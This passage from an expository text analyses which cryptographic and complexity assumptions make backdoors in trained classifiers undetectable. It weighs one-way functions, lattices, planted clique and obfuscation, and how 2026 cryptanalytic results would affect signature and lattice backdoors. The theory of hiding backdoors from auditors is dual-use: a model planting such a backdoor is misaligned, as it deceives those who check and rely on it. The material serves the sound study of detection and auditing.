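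If the bank's data are private, the two parties can use secure two-party computation to train the classifier jointly without showing each other their inputs. This forces the company to follow the agreed procedure, but Alam and Saalmann point out that it cannot force either party to supply honest data. If a broker has poisoned the bank's loan records, the classifier will contain the backdoor and come with a valid proof of correct training.

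## The assumptions behind the hardness, and why NP-hardness does not supply them

Nobody has proved unconditionally that a backdoor can escape every efficient detector that reads the whole model, yet be caught by a detector with unlimited computing power. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. The hardness theorems therefore rest on unproved assumptions about what efficient algorithms cannot do, and some of these assumptions are much stronger than others.

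### Why one-way functions are necessary

In 1990, Oded Goldreich proved that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when there are pairs of distributions that efficient programs can sample and that are statistically far apart, but that no efficient observer can distinguish. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Since a secure generator is itself a one-way function, such pairs exist exactly when one-way functions do.

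The generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 illustrates one direction, because its outputs are almost at distance 1 from truly random strings. For the other direction, suppose there are no one-way functions. An efficient algorithm can then invert any efficiently computable function on random inputs. By a 1989 theorem of Impagliazzo and Luby, it can even return an almost uniformly random choice among all the preimages. This gives a detector for backdoors:

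1. Let F be the function that takes a bit b and a random string r. If b = 0, F runs Train with r as its random choices, and if b = 1, it runs Backdoor with r. It outputs the resulting model without the key.
2. Given a model z, find a random preimage (b, r) of z under F and output b.

If honest training produces z with probability P(z) and backdoored training with probability Q(z), the detector outputs 1 with probability Q(z)/(P(z) + Q(z)). Ignoring the small error of the inverter, its advantage is

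½ · Σ (P(z) − Q(z))² / (P(z) + Q(z)),

which is at least TV(P, Q)² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. At a distance of 0.9, for instance, the advantage is at least 0.81. (The inverter may work only for infinitely many values of n, but that is enough to contradict indistinguishability.)

Applying Goldreich's theorem to backdoors is an inference, since the theorem is not about machine learning. The inference is short because the definition by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues already requires Train and Backdoor to be efficient. If an efficient program can also sample from the source of the training data, then one-way functions are necessary for any backdoor that can be detected from the weights only with unlimited computing power.

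They are not known to suffice for a useful one, since merely replacing random bits with a generator's output gives the trainer no control. All known white-box constructions need stronger assumptions.

The argument does not apply to statistically undetectable backdoors, because P and Q are close, but such backdoors still need one-way functions to protect their keys. The program Backdoor efficiently maps random bits to models. If an outsider could invert it, they could find random bits that produce the delivered model, run Backdoor on those bits and obtain a working key.

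Neither argument helps a bank that can only query the model, because the bank has no description of the model to invert. A single secret input among 2ⁿ stays hidden from the bank even if one-way functions do not exist.

### Comparing two training programs

An auditor might have the finished model and the code of both the agreed training program and the one the company ran. Suppose each program is a circuit that turns random bits into a model. The auditor wants to know whether the two circuits produce nearly the same distribution of models or very different ones.

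In 1997, Amit Sahai and Salil Vadhan proved that this problem is complete for the class statistical zero knowledge (SZK) when the distance is guaranteed to be at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. For a problem in SZK, a prover with unlimited computing power can convince an efficient verifier that the answer is "yes" while revealing essentially nothing else.

The prover can show that the programs are far apart by passing a repeated test. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two programs, runs it and shows the prover the resulting model. The prover must say which program produced it. At a distance of at least 2/3 the prover can be right at least 83 per cent of the time, and at a distance of at most 1/3 at most 67 per cent of the time, so repeating the test distinguishes the two cases. A correct answer reveals only the result of the coin flip, which the verifier already knows. To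 prevent the prover's mistakes from revealing anything, Sahai and Vadhan first transform the programs so that the distance becomes either almost 0 or almost 1.

SZK problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, because if one were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. They may still be hard enough for cryptography. Rafail Ostrovsky showed in 1991 that if some SZK problem is hard on average, one-way functions exist.

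The completeness theorem concerns the worst case over arbitrary pairs of programs, so an auditor who had the company's real program might still find the lines that plant the key. The theorem also does not cover small distances. The 0.03 in the example of a statistically undetectable backdoor would count as close under the theorem.

### Why P ≠ NP is not known to be enough

If P differs from NP, every efficient algorithm for the trigger problem fails on some networks. But the company needs a procedure that reliably produces hard networks along with a trigger for each. Impagliazzo's 1995 survey describes possible worlds in which P differs from NP but no such procedure exists. In Heuristica, hard instances of NP problems exist but are infeasible to find. In Pessiland, anyone can generate hard instances, but nobody can generate them along with their solutions, so one-way functions do not exist.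 There, the company could deliver a network whose triggers nobody can find, but it would not know one either.

Two papers from 2006 suggest that the usual kind of reduction cannot rule out these worlds. A reduction could rule them out by using any algorithm that inverts a certain function to solve an NP-complete problem. That function would then be one-way unless every problem in NP had an efficient randomised algorithm.

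A reduction is non-adaptive if its queries do not depend on the answers to earlier ones. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved that if there is a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to solving some NP problem on random instances, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Akavia, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Moshkovitz showed that a non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to inverting a one-way function would collapse the hierarchy to its second level.

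The proofs use the predictable statistics of random questions. Suppose a reduction could show that a formula is unsatisfiable by asking random NP questions. A verifier could send those questions to a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The prover must support every "yes" with a certificate, so it can lie only by answering "no". If the verifier knows what share of random questions have the answer "yes", it can detect the lies because there will be too many "no" answers. The verifier could therefore check quickly, with the prover's help, that a formula is unsatisfiable, which most researchers believe is impossible in general.

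Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow had used a similar argument in 1993 to show that no NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Random self-reduction lets the bank remove a backdoor from a linear rule by querying the rule on random inputs.

These results do not rule out deriving one-way functions from P ≠ NP, because they leave open most reductions that choose later questions after seeing earlier answers. Akavia and colleagues also claimed to rule out such reductions for functions whose number of preimages can be verified, but withdrew the claim in 2010 after finding a gap in the proof. Bogdanov and Christina Brzuska proved the claim in 2015.

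### What lattices offer instead

Lattice cryptography does have reductions from worst-case problems to random instances, beginning with Miklós Ajtai's in 1996. These reductions do not contradict the barriers, because the worst-case problems they start from are probably not NP-hard.

The relevant problems require only approximate answers. One example is deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector in an n-dimensional lattice has length at most 1 or more than some factor γ. Under standard assumptions, researchers have proved hardness based on NP-complete problems only for factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 2005, Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev proved that the problem is in both NP and co-NP once γ is about √n. If it were NP-hard at that factor, NP would equal co-NP. Cryptographic reductions typically need a larger factor, n or more, which makes the problem easier.

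A network's collision problem is hard if such lattice problems are hard in the worst case. But their worst-case hardness does not follow from P ≠ NP, because they might be easy even if NP-complete problems are not.

### How obfuscation would close the gap

Indistinguishability obfuscation would make worst-case hardness sufficient. Komargodski, Moran and colleagues proved in 2014 that if it exists and NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, then one-way functions exist. (Strictly, every such algorithm must fail at all large enough input lengths.)

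Their one-way function takes a random string r and obfuscates a circuit that always outputs 0, using r for the random choices. Someone who could invert this function could test whether a formula is satisfiable by obfuscating the formula and running the inverter on the result to search for a string r that produces it.

- If the formula is unsatisfiable, it computes the same function as the all-zero circuit. The two obfuscations then look alike to every efficient algorithm, so the inverter succeeds about as often as usual.
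- If the formula is satisfiable, the obfuscated program outputs 1 somewhere. No string r can produce it from the all-zero circuit, so the inverter must fail.

If obfuscation existed but one-way functions did not, there would be an efficient randomised algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Theorems that assume both obfuscation and one-way functions, such as the one on obfuscated networks, could therefore assume worst-case hardness of NP instead of one-way functions. Obfuscation alone would not be enough, because it could exist without one-way functions. If P equalled NP, there would be no one-way functions, but an efficient program could obfuscate every circuit perfectly by replacing it with the alphabetically first circuit of minimum size that computes the same function.

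### Ranking the assumptions

The table starts with the mildest assumption, and only that placement is proven. The order of the others is a judgement based on the evidence, since nobody has shown, for instance, that the hardness of lattice problems implies the hardness of finding planted cliques, or the reverse.

| Assumption | What rests on it | Main support | What would survive a break |
|---|---|---|---|
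| One-way functions exist | Signature backdoors and, indirectly, everything below | Many unrelated candidates | Limits on queries and statistical closeness |
| Approximate lattice problems are hard | Fourier backdoors and the keys of statistically undetectable ones | Worst-case reductions and decades of attacks | Signature backdoors from other one-way functions |
| Planted clique and sparse PCA are hard | Backdoors hidden as a sparse spike | Lower bounds for restricted algorithms | All backdoors of other types |
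| Secure obfuscation exists | Backdoors in obfuscated networks and the limit on run-time detection | A construction from older assumptions | All backdoors of other types |

One-way functions are the most basic assumption because hard lattice problems and hard planted cliques each imply them. For planted clique, this follows from the inverting detector. The distributions of ordinary graphs and graphs with a planted clique have statistical distance close to 1, so if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient detector could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

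Breaking one candidate would not refute the assumption that one-way functions exist. Leonid Levin constructed a universal function that is one-way if any function is. It is far too slow to use, but because it exists, the signature theorem does not depend on choosing the right candidate.

Efficient algorithms for lattice problems would make one of the two lattice-based backdoors, the Fourier backdoor, detectable. The other, the statistically undetectable backdoor, would stay hidden because the proof of its undetectability uses no hardness assumption, but outsiders could find collisions as close as the key holder's.

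No known worst-case reduction supports the hardness of planted clique, and the problem is not very hard by cryptographic standards. A random graph with 10,000 vertices contains about 2 × 10²⁰ cliques of all sizes. A computer that examined a trillion per second could list them all in about seven years, and it would find a planted clique of 50 vertices long before finishing. Trying all 128-bit seeds would take far more work. In general, the search takes about n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

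The evidence that no polynomial-time method works has grown since the lower bounds for statistical algorithms. In 2016, Barak, Hopkins and colleagues showed that the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of optimisation techniques, also fails until the clique has nearly √n vertices. An efficient clique detector would remove the main evidence that sparse PCA is hard, but it would not necessarily make sparse PCA easy, because the reduction turns clique detection into sparse PCA, not the reverse.

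Obfuscation comes last because it needs several assumptions at once. The 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai and its successors rely on assumptions about bilinear maps, which are built from elliptic curves, and about noisy linear equations. A large quantum computer could break the bilinear maps. Breaking any one of these assumptions would leave the obfuscator without a security proof, although another construction might replace it.

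### If P equalled NP

The trigger problem would then become easy. Checking a proposed patch is a co-NP question, so it would take polynomial time. The whole problem would then be in NP, with the patch as its certificate, and therefore in P. The bank could also find a trigger by fixing one symbol at a time and asking whether the rest can be completed, so Wurm's completeness theorem would no longer be an obstacle to scanning.

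If P = NP, computational hiding would fail as well. Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 theorem implies that one could then efficiently estimate how many solutions a quickly checkable condition has. The bank could estimate how many random strings make honest training produce the delivered model, and how many make backdoored training produce it. Comparing the two estimates would give the bank nearly the best possible detector, which would expose the Fourier and sparse-PCA backdoors.

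Estimating these numbers would not expose a statistically undetectable backdoor, because they are nearly equal for almost every model. But whether the first-layer matrix sends some small whole-number vector close to zero is an NP question, so outsiders could find the vector one digit at a time, and the backdoor's key would give its holder almost no advantage over them.

If P = NP, the bank could also defend itself at run time. Finding a circuit of limited size that fits a list of labelled examples is an NP search problem, so all polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently PAC learnable. The defence of Christiano and colleagues, which trains models on fresh samples and takes a vote, would then work for all such circuits.

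Some limits would remain even if P = NP. A bank that can only query the model would still need as many queries to find a secret trigger. The bound of Pichler and colleagues on universal detectors of poisoned data would also survive, because it limits what can be inferred from the data. Repair with real-valued weights might stay hard, since nobody knows whether P = NP would make the existential theory of the reals easy. An algorithm that solved an NP-complete problem in time that grows like n¹⁰⁰ would prove that P = NP, but it would be too slow for a bank to use.

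### What fell with the exponential-time hypothesis

The October 2026 refutation was of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. ETH says that satisfiability takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called this a reasonable conjecture because the best algorithms barely improved on brute force. By late November 2026 there was a simpler refutation, reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

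Several lower bounds for cliques no longer have valid proofs. Computational Complexity lists the claims that finding the largest clique in a graph with n vertices takes 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, and that finding a clique of size k takes roughly n^(ck) steps. The strong exponential-time hypothesis, which set an even higher bound for satisfiability with longer clauses, was also refuted. Researchers had used it to argue that some problems with quadratic-time algorithms cannot be solved much faster. One such problem is computing the edit distance between two strings, which is the fewest letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

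None of the backdoor constructions relies on these bounds. They require only that every polynomial-time algorithm fail, and the new algorithm takes much longer than polynomial time. If we ignore the constant in its exponent and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent for n variables is 3n/4 when n = 2⁶⁴ and doesn't fall to n/2 until n = 2²⁵⁶.

The algorithm also does not help recover a short secret. Using a satisfiability algorithm to search for a generator's seed requires writing the generator as a formula, usually with one variable for each gate in its circuit. For a circuit with 20,000 gates, the estimated running time has an exponent of about 20,000, compared with only 128 for trying every seed.

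The loss of these bounds does not affect the planted clique assumption, because the bounds concerned worst-case graphs and nobody had derived the hardness of planted cliques from them.

The technique behind the refutation has also been applied to lattice problems. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that ChatGPT wrote with much prompting from Nigel Smart, encodes the search for a secret made of zeros and ones as a network of small logical tables, then applies the technique to that network. Under suitable conditions on the noise, the running time is slightly below exponential. The method would beat existing attacks only at astronomical problem sizes, so it matters mainly for theorems that assume exponential hardness of lattice problems.

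### Structured and unstructured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which practical lattice cryptography uses to save space. The matrices of these lattices consist of n-by-n blocks. Only n numbers determine each block, because every column is a shifted copy of the one before, with a change of sign where an entry wraps around. The rank k is the number of such components in the lattice.

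CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who had received the results in advance, gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial, only slightly above polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded shortly before the paper appeared that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

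This conclusion is too strong for the systems in use because of the dependence on k. If we ignore k and all constants, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴ for n = 256. But CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two current US lattice standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Larger versions of these standards gain security by increasing k while n stays at 256, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that practical attacks on lattice systems essentially ignore the structure.

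The algorithm does not apply to the lattice-based backdoors, because their matrices contain independent random numbers and have no repeated blocks. An honest network's first layer has no repeated blocks, so a backdoor that imitates it cannot have any. A company that used a compact lattice signature would be more exposed, because its checker might depend on a structured lattice.

Anthropic reported no better attack, classical or quantum, on unstructured lattices, and CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for their security. Three accompanying papers strengthen their foundations. One of them reduces the search for approximately shortest lattice vectors to the short integer solution problem, according to *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026). That problem is to find a small whole-number combination of random vectors that equals zero modulo q, so it is closely related to finding collisions in a network.

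An efficient quantum algorithm for all lattices would be much more damaging. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes an attempt from August that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted within weeks. They showed that the algorithm itself fails, so a better analysis could not fix it. Bernstein (2026) noted their computer-checked proof that the computation it needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9).

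### The December findings and models already delivered

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues observed that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic building block, and wrote that nobody expected them to. The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES, though neither attack affected a system in use.

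The expectation lasted only until 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the November lattice papers.

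Signature backdoors can in principle survive such a discovery, because they work with any secure signature scheme and the theorem needs only some one-way function. It is less clear whether obfuscation would survive. The construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai depends on elliptic curves with bilinear maps, and we cannot tell from the statement whether the weaknesses extend to them. Some other candidate obfuscators use only lattices, but their security rests on newer assumptions.

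A backdoor in a delivered model is more vulnerable to new attacks than an internet protocol, because websites can switch to new algorithms, but the company cannot replace the signature checker in the bank's classifier without delivering a new version. If someone later breaks the signature scheme, anyone with the classifier's full description can read the public key and forge triggers. White-box undetectability can also be lost later, because a bank that keeps its old models can test them again whenever a better algorithm appears.
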